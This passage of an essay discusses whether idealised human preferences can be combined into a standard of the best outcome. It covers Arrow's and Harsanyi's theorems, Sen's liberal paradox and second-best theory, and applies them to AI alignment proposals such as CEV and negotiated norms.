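The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that fully rational people must agree in their desires, because a rational desire must have a justification that other people could also accept. If two people know all the facts, including each other's desires, and still want different things, each can see that the other reasons just as well and remains unpersuaded. Neither can then regard her own desire as justified in Smith's sense.

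In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) replies that this argument fails if people may justify a desire by referring to themselves. One person may prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the values she grew up with, while another prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason, and they can understand each other perfectly. Moral preferences may work this way too. In Adler's example, Sarah sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher taxes for the sake of equality, even if this substantially reduces total well-being. Her reason is that equality fits her deepest values, and Adler sees nothing incoherent in this. He grants that rationality may turn out to require what Smith says, just as water turned out to be H₂O, but thinks it is reasonable to doubt that it will.

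Ideal advisers would probably agree on some questions but not others. Adler finds it hard to believe that any ideal adviser would prefer a world in which someone tortures ten babies to an otherwise identical world without torture. He can more easily imagine ideal advisers disagreeing, as people do today, about whether an injury, a loss of liberty or a period of suffering is worst.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, warns against predicting future agreement from what people agree on now. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these help with almost any aim. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure diseases. With much more advanced technology, the first might design a life of uniform bliss with few desires, which the second would consider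 a poor life. The essay compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be far apart.

Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

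Two people who both want to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. If there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why different people would answer all these questions the same way. If there are such facts, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but they may find the truth too alien to act on.

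These are good reasons to doubt that people would agree on the very best future, which Forethought considers a narrow target. They are weaker reasons to doubt that people would agree on avoiding disasters or improving ordinary lives.

People who disagree might also trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, and a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wants. Or people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who have both. Such deals don't require a common ranking, but they depend on who owns the galaxies and on whether anyone can gain by making threats.

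### Why no rule for combining rankings is perfect

Suppose a bequest will pay for one new service in a village: a clinic, a library or a bus. The three trustees rank the options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | Clinic | Library | Bus |
| Tomas | Library | Bus | Clinic |
| Edie | Bus | Clinic | Library |

Noor and Edie prefer the clinic to the library, Noor and Tomas prefer the library to the bus, and Tomas and Edie prefer the bus to the clinic. Whichever option the trustees choose, two of the three would prefer another.

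Better information may have caused this cycle. Suppose Edie used to put the clinic first because she thought it would have a physiotherapist. At that time, the clinic beat both other options by two votes to one. When she learned that it wouldn't have one, she moved the bus above it, and the village no longer had a majority choice. Another fact might break the cycle by changing someone's mind again. But if the three trustees now know everything relevant and simply have different priorities, more information won't break it.

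Arrow showed that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He published his theorem in 1950 and corrected it in 1963, after another economist found an error. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a single ranking for society. If there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no such rule meets all the conditions in this table.

| Condition | What it requires | What people can do if they give it up |
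|---|---|---|
| Collective ordering | Society can compare any two options, and its ranking never runs in a circle | Leave some options unranked |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Use majority voting where people's rankings are similar enough |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society | Impose a fixed ranking, whatever people want |
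| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | Give points for each place in a ranking, or measure how strongly people feel |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's preferences always prevail | Let one person decide |

A case with two people shows why. Suppose Noor prefers the clinic to the library, Tomas prefers the library to the clinic, and the rule ranks the clinic higher. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way, whatever they think of the bus. Now take their rankings from the first table. The rule puts the clinic above the library, as before, and the library above the bus, because both of them prefer the library. To avoid a circle, it must then put the clinic above the bus. But Tomas prefers the bus to the clinic, so the rule follows Noor's preference on that pair too. Repeating this step with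 other rankings shows that the rule follows her preference in every disagreement, which makes her a dictator.

Treating disagreements as ties doesn't help. If the clinic and the library tie and both people prefer the library to the bus, the clinic must still rank above the bus, so Noor's preference prevails. With more people, a similar argument shows that if a group can settle every question, some smaller group within it can too. Repeating the argument leads to a single person who can settle every question.

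The theorem doesn't depend on how people arrived at their rankings, so it applies to idealised preferences as much as to actual ones. Idealisation could avoid the problem only by ruling out the combinations of rankings that cause it, which means giving up the unrestricted domain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some writers conclude that government by the will of the people is an illusion, while others think it is unreasonable to require all of Arrow's conditions. Someone who wants to define the best outcome can agree with the second group, but must then decide which condition to drop.

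### Which condition should go?

Suppose the trustees had to decide only how much to spend on the clinic, and that each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The middle of the three favourites then beats every other amount in a majority vote. Arrow discovered in 1948 that preferences of this kind, known as single-peaked, make majority voting consistent, and then found that Duncan Black had already published the same result.

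This doesn't help with the choice between the clinic, the library and the bus. If preferences are single-peaked, the middle option on the line is nobody's last choice. Here, each option is somebody's last choice, so no order makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

Cato and Lutz argue that shared customs and moral codes can make people's preferences similar enough to combine. But these have to come from outside the procedure that combines preferences, because Arrow's theorem would also apply to a collective choice of moral code. A definition that relies on idealised people's preferences becoming alike likewise needs an independent reason why they would.

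We could instead let some options remain unranked. Adler proves that if a rule treats all advisers equally and meets the domain condition, the independence condition and a slightly stronger version of the Pareto condition, it must be what he calls the Unanimity Rule. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another only if every adviser thinks so. If one adviser in eight billion disagrees with the rest, neither option is better, nor are they equally good. In the village, the rule can't rank any of the three services above another. CEV would face a milder version of this problem, because it could require less than full agreement.

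Adler concedes that the Unanimity Rule may leave too much undecided and that this could be a reason to give up independence, but he still finds independence plausible. Suppose one policy makes people happier and another makes them freer. It would be odd if their ranking depended on whether the government was also considering a third policy to improve health.

Clubs often use a points system, which violates independence. In Arrow's example, voters give four points to their first choice, three to their second, and so on. Two voters rank the candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Candidate *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y* drops out and everyone moves the remaining candidates up, *x* and *z* tie, although every voter thought *y* was worse than *x*. Arrow objected that the result of an election should not depend on whether a losing candidate dies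 before or after the vote.

This objection is weaker against a definition of the best outcome, because a definition can cover every feasible outcome at once, so none will drop out later. But someone still has to decide what counts as a separate outcome. If we list a library with a red door and one with a green door as different options, we widen the points gap between options ranked above the library and those ranked below it. The points system also fails to choose in the village, where the services all tie because each comes first, second and third once.

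### Harsanyi's case for adding

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem uses utilities that carry more information than rankings, because they reflect the risks people would take. Suppose Edie is indifferent between getting the clinic for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of the bus and a 30% chance of the library. If her utility is 1 for the bus and 0 for the library, her utility for the clinic is 0.7.

Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses between gambles consistently, by the standard rules of expected utility, and that the planner does too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner. It follows that the planner ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

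*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *aₙuₙ*.

If the planner also prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

To see why, we can write each outcome as a list of utilities, one for each person. Because the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, the planner's value for an outcome depends only on this list. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is the average of her utilities in the two. The planner also values gambles by their expected utility, so the coin toss must be worth the average of the planner's values for the two outcomes. Averaging the lists must therefore average the planner's values, and the same holds for every other probability. Only weighted sums of people's utilities have this property, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

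A planner who cares about equality in some other way can go against a preference that everyone shares. Suppose one outcome gives two people utilities of 10 and 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives them 4 each. A planner who looks only at the worse-off person values these outcomes at 0, 0 and 4, and so prefers the third to a coin toss between the first two. But the coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both prefer the toss. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, uses this kind of conflict to argue that an AI acting for humanity should add up utilities. Its author thinks equality is valuable only because people dislike risk, which their utilities already reflect.

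The planner could avoid opposing everyone by looking at each person's prospects before the toss. The toss would then be worth 5. But the planner would prefer tossing a coin to choosing either of the two unequal outcomes, despite being indifferent between them, which violates expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this preference makes sense, because the toss gives both people a fair chance.

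A commenter on the forum post makes a similar point about bargaining. Suppose one agent cares only about filling 90% of the universe with paperclips and another only about filling 90% of it with staples. If they fought, each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that simply chose paperclips would leave the second agent worse off than fighting would, so the AI must use a lottery to avoid harming either agent. If fairness in people's chances matters for its own sake, we should reject Harsanyi's assumption about the planner.

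Idealisation does remove another difficulty, which is that people sometimes agree only because some of them are mistaken. Two neighbours may both prefer a court case to a settlement because each is 90% sure of winning. At least one of them is badly wrong, so their agreement gives a planner little reason to send them to court. Such agreement would disappear if everyone had the same full information. The post's author gives much the same answer to commenters who worry about differing beliefs.

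### How much does each person count?

Harsanyi's theorem shows that a planner must use some set of weights, but not which weights to use. Like temperature, utility has an arbitrary zero and unit. We could multiply all of Tomas's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten without changing any decision. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until we have chosen a unit for each person.

Suppose Pia and Quentin are choosing a holiday together. The first two rows of this table show their utilities, and the other rows show two ways of adding them.

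| | Mountains | Lake | Coast | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quentin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with equal ranges | 1 | **1.1** | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with equal variances | **2.38** | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

The simplest method is to scale each person's numbers so that the gap between best and worst is the same for both. The gap is already 1 for each person, so we add the numbers, and they go to the lake.

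We could instead equalise the variances, which measure how far each person's ratings typically are from their average. Pia's ratings vary less than Quentin's, because she likes only one of the four options much. We therefore divide her ratings by 0.42 and his by 0.5, which gives her 1.19 times his weight. The mountains win whenever her weight is more than 1.11 times his, so Pia and Quentin now go to the mountains.

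As with the points system, the result of the second method can depend on whether the list includes an option nobody would choose. If we delete staying at home, which is worth 0 to both of them, and equalise the variances again, the lake wins by 2.34 to 2.22.

Neither method measures how much Pia and Quentin care. Quentin may hardly mind where they go, in which case both methods overstate how much he cares. Negishi's weights, which reproduce the market's outcome, are another way to combine their preferences, but they give more influence to whoever is richer.

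Some people who dislike adding utilities worry about a "utility monster", a being that benefits so much more from every resource than others do that the planner gives it everything. One reply, given in the forum post, is that we can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. That solves the problem, but if the monster really benefits so much, the planner needs a moral reason to count its benefits for less.

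### Adding or multiplying

Nash's bargaining rule multiplies people's gains, which avoids having to choose a common unit, but it needs a starting point from which to measure those gains.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the sum or the product. They asked adults in the United States to imagine advising a local health department on three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit, shorten waiting or travel times, or lengthen people's lives. In one example, one proposal would save two groups $101 each per visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

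When each benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. When the researchers drew benefits at random from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed about 17% of the time. The main test used 18 of the scenarios in which the rules disagreed and presented each in four contexts. Some participants saw a bar chart in which area represented the sum, some saw a three-dimensional chart in which volume represented the product, and others saw both charts or neither. In each case, participants chose which of the three proposals was the "best compromise".

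| Charts | Chose the larger product | Chose the larger sum | Chose the best option when both rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

In each row, the first two percentages come from 216 responses and the last from 132. Random guessing would give 33%. The product was most popular among people who saw the chart that represented the sum, so the charts probably didn't bias them towards it. Many people seem to have found the task hard without charts, since only 42% chose the best option even when it was the same under both rules.

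The study is good evidence that people don't like to add up raw dollars or days, but much weaker evidence against adding up utilities. As Moore and colleagues note, maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. Someone who thinks the first few dollars help a group most could add up everyone's utility and still choose $51 each. The word "compromise" may matter too, because it suggests an outcome that every group can accept, which may differ from the best one.

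The result also depends on the starting point. If each group already saves $100 per visit and we multiply total savings, the unequal proposal wins, because 101 × 201 × 201 is greater than 151 × 151 × 151. Popular support for the product rule therefore doesn't establish which starting point to use.

### Imagining being someone else

To choose weights on principle, we need to compare different people's well-being. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, begin with a claim hardly anyone would dispute, that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. If each person's preferences determine only her own well-being, it is hard to explain what makes this true. Victoria's preferences rank her possible lives and the slave's rank his, but neither ranking shows whether her life was better than his.

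Harsanyi's solution was to use extended preferences, which rank positions in life as well as outcomes. Someone might prefer being Pia in the mountains, with Pia's tastes, to being Quentin by the lake, with Quentin's. If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could use them as a common measure of well-being.

People who agree about what shapes tastes can still disagree about which life is better. Two people may both know exactly how a monk became contented and an inventor became restless, but differ about whether they would rather be the monk or the inventor. This is an objection to Harsanyi's view that people would share idealised preferences because the same psychological laws shape everyone's tastes.

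If people's extended preferences differ, we have to combine them, and we face Arrow's problem again. Adler earlier suggested that one position is at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences agree that it is. Greaves and Lederman reply that this would leave a huge number of lives incomparable. Counting every extended preference that a rational person could have would leave even more lives incomparable, because one possible person with unusual preferences would be enough to block a comparison.

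Greaves and Lederman consider restricting the range of preferences or allowing less orderly comparisons of well-being, but recommend giving up independence instead. Comparing Victoria with the slave would then also involve people's preferences about other lives. They recommend this only to people who want to keep extended preferences, and they themselves think some other objections to extended preferences are fatal.

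Even shared extended preferences wouldn't determine the rule for combining people's preferences. Cato and Lutz describe how Peter Hammond, in the 1970s, used extended preferences and a fairness condition to derive a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person. Someone who rejected the fairness condition could use the same comparisons to maximise total welfare.

### Who should read the novel?

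The economist Amartya Sen showed that respecting everyone's preferences can conflict with letting people run their own lives. His example used *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. He discusses the problem in "The Liberal Paradox", a chapter of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970).

Either a prude or his less prudish neighbour could read the only copy of the book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt his neighbour. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, because he finds the idea amusing. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

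Suppose each man may decide whether to read the book himself if the other isn't going to. The prude doesn't want to read it, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. The neighbour does want to read it, so the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it. Each of these three outcomes is therefore worse than another, so none of them is best.

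INET's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators* states the general result that we can't always follow unanimous preferences if we also let individuals each settle at least one personal matter. More information wouldn't help these two, who may both know exactly what is in the book. Calm reflection might make them less interested in each other's reading, but clear thinking doesn't guarantee that.

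In an ideal market, the men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the neighbour doesn't. Both prefer this to what they would do separately. But each then does the opposite of what he would choose for himself, and somebody has to check that the prude reads the book. If we instead ignore each man's preferences about the other's reading, the neighbour reads the book and the prude doesn't. This protects their freedom but overrides a preference they share. Sen concluded that society should not always follow unanimous preferences, since it can matter why people have them.

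### Should malicious preferences count?

The prude means well and the neighbour is only teasing him, but people can also want to hurt each other. Suppose 20 spectators would each gain 1 unit of utility from seeing Vera humiliated, and she would lose 15. A planner who adds up utilities would humiliate her, because the spectators' total gain of 20 exceeds her loss of 15.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi tried to prevent this in two steps. He first replaced people's actual preferences with their "true preferences", the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the right state of mind for a rational choice. He then excluded true preferences that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The second step is needed because information and careful thought may not always remove malice. They may remove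 a hatred based on a false rumour, but some of Vera's spectators may understand her suffering perfectly and enjoy it for that reason.

Harsanyi argued that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. The argument is attractive, but it relies on a moral standard that doesn't come from the spectators' preferences, since they would not have chosen to exclude themselves. Someone who uses Harsanyi's rule to define the best outcome has therefore already decided that pleasure in cruelty doesn't matter, and can't present that as a result of combining what people want.

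Ignoring all preferences about other people, kind or cruel, would make the exclusion look more neutral, but it would also ignore a mother's hopes for her child and anyone's wish to end poverty in another country. Adler counts only self-interested preferences towards a person's well-being, but he has ideal advisers judge outcomes by their impartial preferences. Requiring impartiality excludes the wish to hurt a personal enemy, but not the wish of a fanatic who wants heretics to suffer and sincerely says that he should too if he ever becomes one.

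Adler considers the objection that words such as "impartial" are themselves moral. He answers that they may refer to psychological states that we can describe without moral language. He may be right, but we can describe other states, such as loyalty to one's family, in the same way, so we still need a reason to let the impartial state decide.

Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem, because malicious people can gain power without outnumbering their victims. If an AI may not leave anyone worse off than before, it can't free a slave whose kidnapper enjoys keeping them, because the kidnapper would be worse off, as a commenter on the forum post about Harsanyi's theorem points out. Under the Unanimity Rule, one person who wants the opposite of what everyone else wants can stop any outcome from counting as better than another.

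Bargaining can reward malice directly. Suppose a medicine is worth £100 to Vera, but she may take it only if she and Sol reach an agreement. They use Nash's rule, and an extra pound is worth the same to each of them however much they have. If Sol doesn't care whether Vera recovers, she pays him £50 and they each gain £50. If he is spiteful and would pay £40 to prevent her recovery, she pays him £70 and they each gain £30. If he is kind and her recovery is worth £20 to him, she pays him £40. Sol therefore receives the most money when he is spiteful and the least when he is kind. The fanatics in Cederborg's objection to CEV gain influence in a similar way.

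If Vera has the right to decide about her own medicine, she doesn't need Sol's agreement and pays him nothing. But someone must write that right into the rule before the bargaining starts. Sen's example shows that such rights can override even a preference that everyone shares.

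## Can a definition nobody can compute guide real choices?

Nobody can work out what eight billion people would want with full information, or which deals they would make if they could hide nothing, so a council that has to choose a site for a clinic by next month can't base its choice on the answer. That would be a fatal flaw in a method for making decisions, but philosophers offered these definitions as standards of what is best, and a standard doesn't have to include a method for reaching the best outcome.

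In chess, the best move is the one that secures the best result a player can force against perfect play. Nobody can calculate it in most positions, so players use rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre of the board. The forced result is still the standard, and it explains why controlling the centre is usually good advice and what went wrong when the advice loses a game.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI systems that learn from many people's ratings. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Counting every answer equally is a reasonable way to measure enjoyment. But if the company also cares about authors' rights, it may do better to give copyright holders a veto. On this view, people should choose a rule for combining answers by how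 well it serves their aims under real conditions.

The obvious method, making the real world resemble the ideal process as closely as possible, can backfire, as economists showed seventy years ago. If we remove some secrets or correct some false beliefs but can't deal with them all, the outcome may be worse than if we had done nothing.

### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

In a 1956 article on the theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents a society from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome, it is generally no longer best to meet the others. The economist Harry Johnson encouraged the article's publication, according to *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025).

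Suppose a single company makes a cleaning fluid for £20 a tonne, and each tonne does £50 of damage to people downstream. At a price of £*p*, buyers want 100 − *p* tonnes a day. Unlike in an ideal market, the company has no competitors and isn't charged for the damage. An output of *Q* tonnes is worth 100*Q* − *Q*²/2 to the buyers. Subtracting the costs of production and damage leaves 30*Q* − *Q*²/2.

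| | Tonnes a day | Value after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no charge for damage | 40 | £400 |
| Competition, no charge | 80 | −£800 |
| Monopoly, £50 charge | 15 | £337.50 |
| Competition, £50 charge | 30 | £450 |

Fixing both faults raises the total from £400 to £450, but fixing either one alone lowers it. The monopolist holds back output to keep the price high, which also limits the pollution. Introducing competition alone removes that limit, while imposing the £50 charge alone makes the monopolist cut output further. If the government can't end the monopoly, it should charge £20 a tonne, which brings output to 30. In this simple case the lower charge achieves the full £450, but with many goods and many faults, some loss usually remains.

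Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, restates the lesson as a point about context, since the same policy can help one economy and harm another. He disputes the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that governments should often meet the ideal conditions piecemeal when they can reach neither the best outcome nor the second best. One reason to agree with Ng is that a government has no reason to depart from an ideal condition in one direction rather than the other if it doesn't know which way the economy's other faults push. But a government that knows about the monopoly does know which way it pushes. *Second-Best Theory* (2017) describes how economists moved from testing such piecemeal policies to designing policy for an economy that they assume will keep some of its faults.

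Abolishing secrecy can backfire in the same way. Suppose 100 villagers vote on whether to open a footpath across a landowner's field. Sixty want the path, but thirty of those sixty rent their cottages from the landowner, who opposes it. With a secret ballot, the path wins by 60 to 40. If the ballot is public, the landowner can evict any tenant who votes for the path, so the thirty tenants vote against it and the path loses by 70 to 30. An ideal market would rule out such threats, but here secrecy is the tenants' only protection.

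The village could give the tenants secure leases before opening the ballot, or it could publish the landowner's accounts and keep the ballot secret. Exposing powerful people before everyone else might not work either, though it seems a sensible rule. If the accounts showed that the estate was nearly bankrupt, its lenders might demand their money back, and the tenants could lose their homes anyway.

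*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from policies to moral principles. If a perfectly just society would follow several principles and we can't follow one of them, following the rest as closely as we can may not be best. So someone whose ideal combines openness with equal power can't conclude that more openness is always an improvement.

### Judging institutions by how they cope

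The government could set the right charge for the monopolist only if it knew the demand for the fluid, its cost and the damage it did. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* objects that such models may suit a blackboard but can't help people analyse public issues. Pennington (2017) goes further in *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets* and rejects the ideal as a basis for comparing institutions. Like Chappell, who argued that perfect people would make any constitution work, he sees little reason to prefer one institution to another under ideal conditions. The important differences appear only when people are ignorant and selfish, so Pennington would judge institutions under those conditions.

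People are sometimes unaware of what they don't know, so they can't cure all their ignorance by looking things up. A good institution helps them discover their mistakes and limits how far those mistakes spread. It also has to cope with selfish behaviour, such as leaving others to pay for a shared benefit or abusing power. Pennington insists on making the same assumptions about people in every institution, so a critic who says that traders are short-sighted and greedy can't assume that the officials who regulate them are neither.

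The economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that a government might improve on the market because real prices are too crude a signal. Traders often can't tell a lasting change from a passing one, for example. Pennington replies that no institution could transmit full information, so markets only have to do better than officials would. He quotes Stiglitz as conceding that a full correction would require taxes and subsidies on every commodity, and more information than anyone has. A trader who misjudges demand loses her own money, but a regulator who sets the wrong price imposes the mistake on the whole market.

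Pennington concludes that people should usually decide which institutions do what through contracts rather than votes. Some families could care for their own children, others could pay a nursery or join a kibbutz, and everybody could see how each arrangement worked. Jack Knight and James Johnson would have people decide this democratically, because people learn from having to persuade each other and may not learn as much if they can simply leave. Pennington answers that voters have little reason to inform themselves, since one vote hardly ever changes the result. He makes a partial exception for climate change, where he sees a strong case for a global carbon tax, but he worries that a global authority might set the tax so badly that it did more harm than the warming.

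To say that one institution copes better than another, we need to know what counts as coping. Suppose one water company supplies 90% of a town cheaply and the rest not at all, while another supplies everyone at twice the price. Both have survived incompetent managers and greedy shareholders. We can't say which has done better until we decide how much supplying the last 10% matters compared with a lower price for everyone else. Pennington judges economies partly by growth and shortages, and also considers distributive justice. These are plausible measures, but they depend on a view about what is good for people.

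He could reply that a standard of success doesn't have to describe a perfect world. A shopkeeper can tell which of two parcels is heavier without knowing the heaviest possible parcel. I think this is right, and it counts against judging institutions by how closely they resemble a perfect market. But the shopkeeper does need to know that she is comparing weights. An impartial planner's formula can provide such a measure because it scores every outcome, as the formula for the cleaning fluid did. The ideal market picks out only end points, so if a town can't reach any of them, the definition doesn't rank the outcomes the town can reach.

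### Choosing institutions instead of destinations

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that people who want the far future to go well should choose good institutions instead of trying to picture the best end state. They favour markets, with democratic governments to correct market failures. They compare some present-day pessimists to Karl Marx, who noticed real problems in early industrial economies and predicted a crisis, but failed to foresee how markets and elections would respond. Nobody could have predicted, for example, that people who might once have mined coal would become ultrasound technicians.

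Goldstein and Salib ask whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold in a world with very advanced AI and settlements in space. One argument is that rulers who need many supporters have more reason to spend money on things everyone can use. A dictator with £10 million who needs ten supporters can give them £1 million each. A president with the same budget who needs five million votes could give each voter only £2, so building a bridge is a better way to win support. Another argument is that elections correct errors, because voters can remove a government when things go badly, even if they don't know which policy would be best. Goldstein and Salib expect error correction to matter more as the future becomes harder to predict, but concede that the case for pooling many people's judgements may weaken if technology makes individual predictions very accurate.

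Goldstein and Salib criticise the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal to aim for "viatopia", a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals has a 20% chance of seizing power and creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, and that failure is worth nothing. Suppose also that keeping markets and democracy is certain to produce a society worth 45%. Only the coup could reach viatopia, but its expected value is just 10%, so Goldstein and Salib would keep markets and democracy.

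That seems the right choice, but it depends on the percentages. If a different measure of value gave the liberal society 5% and left the other figures unchanged, the coup would have the higher expected value. So Goldstein and Salib still need a standard for judging outcomes. They mostly measure welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and they grant that markets may promote welfare less reliably if it consists of pleasure, art or friendship.

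Liberal institutions may also settle on bad outcomes. Suppose 100 families run businesses, and each earns 10 if they all hire on merit but 6 if they all hire relatives. A family that hires on merit while the others hire relatives earns 4, because nobody else will employ its children. Every family would prefer that they all hired on merit, but none wants to go first. They may keep hiring relatives while voting out one government after another because the economy is weak.

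*Position* (2026) argues that values and institutions often keep each other in place like this. It cites a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. In a European Union survey, 68% agreed that bribery and connections were often the easiest way to get certain public services. The European figure is the better test of liberalism, though it measures what people believe about corruption rather than how much there is.

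Goldstein and Salib can reply that a majority could pass a law against hiring relatives, and that a long-lived dictator might entrench a bad practice for much longer. This is a good reason to prefer democracy, but it is weaker when the victims can't vote, as with animals, foreigners and future generations, because voters may never notice the harm. Goldstein and Salib hope that people who live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Such people might fund scientific discoveries that later generations could share, but they would have less reason to protect a wilderness that none of them wanted to visit.

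Goldstein and Salib have a stronger argument against working out the ideal before acting. MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to decide what a good future would be. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. Unless someone stopped this growth, the world would change beyond recognition while people were still planning for it. An AI might complete the reflection in an hour, but if people rejected its conclusions, someone would have to either impose them or let the AI argue its case like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib call the second option the liberal one. Even if idealised preferences determine what is best, nobody gains the right to rule by claiming to have calculated them.

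### Norms, a floor, or many kinds of flourishing

Suppose Rafa asks a medical chatbot whether his tablets will cure him. The chance is 30%, but he would take them more regularly if he thought it was 60%. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might have to predict whether humanity, on reflection, would want it to lie to him. Several groups of writers on AI have looked for an approach that doesn't depend on such predictions.

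Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to put CEV into practice. They propose that each AI follow norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and medical chatbots would follow standards that patients and doctors could accept. Those standards would probably require a chatbot to tell Rafa the truth. When someone faces a hard choice, as Ines did between the island and the city, a good assistant would help them understand it without claiming to know which option is better.

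This approach avoids ranking every outcome on one scale, and nobody has to trust a single AI with everyone's future. But someone must still decide who takes part in the negotiations and what makes them fair. If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow an AI to follow norms that those people *would* agree on, which brings back extrapolation on a smaller scale. They add that people who disagree can use separate systems if these hardly affect anyone else. That doesn't help when the dispute is about harm to others.

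In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a society's members share a hidden objective and disagree only because of misunderstandings. They cite Yudkowsky's CEV in describing this idea. They think societies survive because they have ways to resolve conflicts between people who want different things. They want AI systems to learn what is appropriate in each setting, so that an assistant for comedy writers can say things that would be unsuitable in a classroom. This doesn't require people to agree on final aims, even after reflection. But they acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour. If everyone at Rafa's clinic expected comforting lies, a chatbot that had learned the local norms might tell him one.

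*Position* makes a similar criticism of negotiated norms, which may be bad if the negotiators' values are bad. It proposes minimum standards that no negotiation can lower. An AI should try to solve the user's actual problem competently, while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. It may decline to answer Rafa, but it may not tell him 60%, even if idealised humanity would approve of the lie. *Position* points out that CEV already relies on accuracy and competence, because people can't know more and think better without them. The other two standards, honesty and lawfulness, limit what even extrapolated wishes can justify.

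Developers can check much of this floor against the facts today, without combining anyone's preferences, but they still have to justify choosing it. *Position* grants that any defence of the floor comes from within a particular tradition, but says each part has an external test. Medical evidence can show that 30% is the accurate figure, but it can't show that accuracy matters more than Rafa's recovery. *Position* also appeals to what people aspire to on reflection, rather than what they reward in the moment. This is a mild form of idealisation, so Enoch's question of why we should correct people's preferences applies too. Above the floor, people will still disagree, for example about whether to judge an education by earnings, independence or its effect on the community.

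*Positive Alignment*, also from 2026, proposes that AI actively support human flourishing as individuals and communities define it for themselves. Rafa might want an assistant that gives blunt statistics or one that breaks bad news gently. A parent could buy a set of values for a home-schooling assistant from an educational charity. Many bodies would share the oversight of AI. The paper describes an early example of public involvement, in which a demographically representative group of 1,000 people drafted principles for one of Anthropic's language models. The resulting model was less biased on several social measures and performed equally well on standard tests.

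Nobody would have to merge everyone's ideals into one, but ideals conflict when one person's idea of flourishing restricts someone else's. If a community wants to keep its daughters out of school, somebody has to decide whether the community or each daughter defines her flourishing. *Positive Alignment* accepts that nobody can settle such conflicts from a neutral position, and it leaves open who has the standing to define success.

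### What the ideal is still good for

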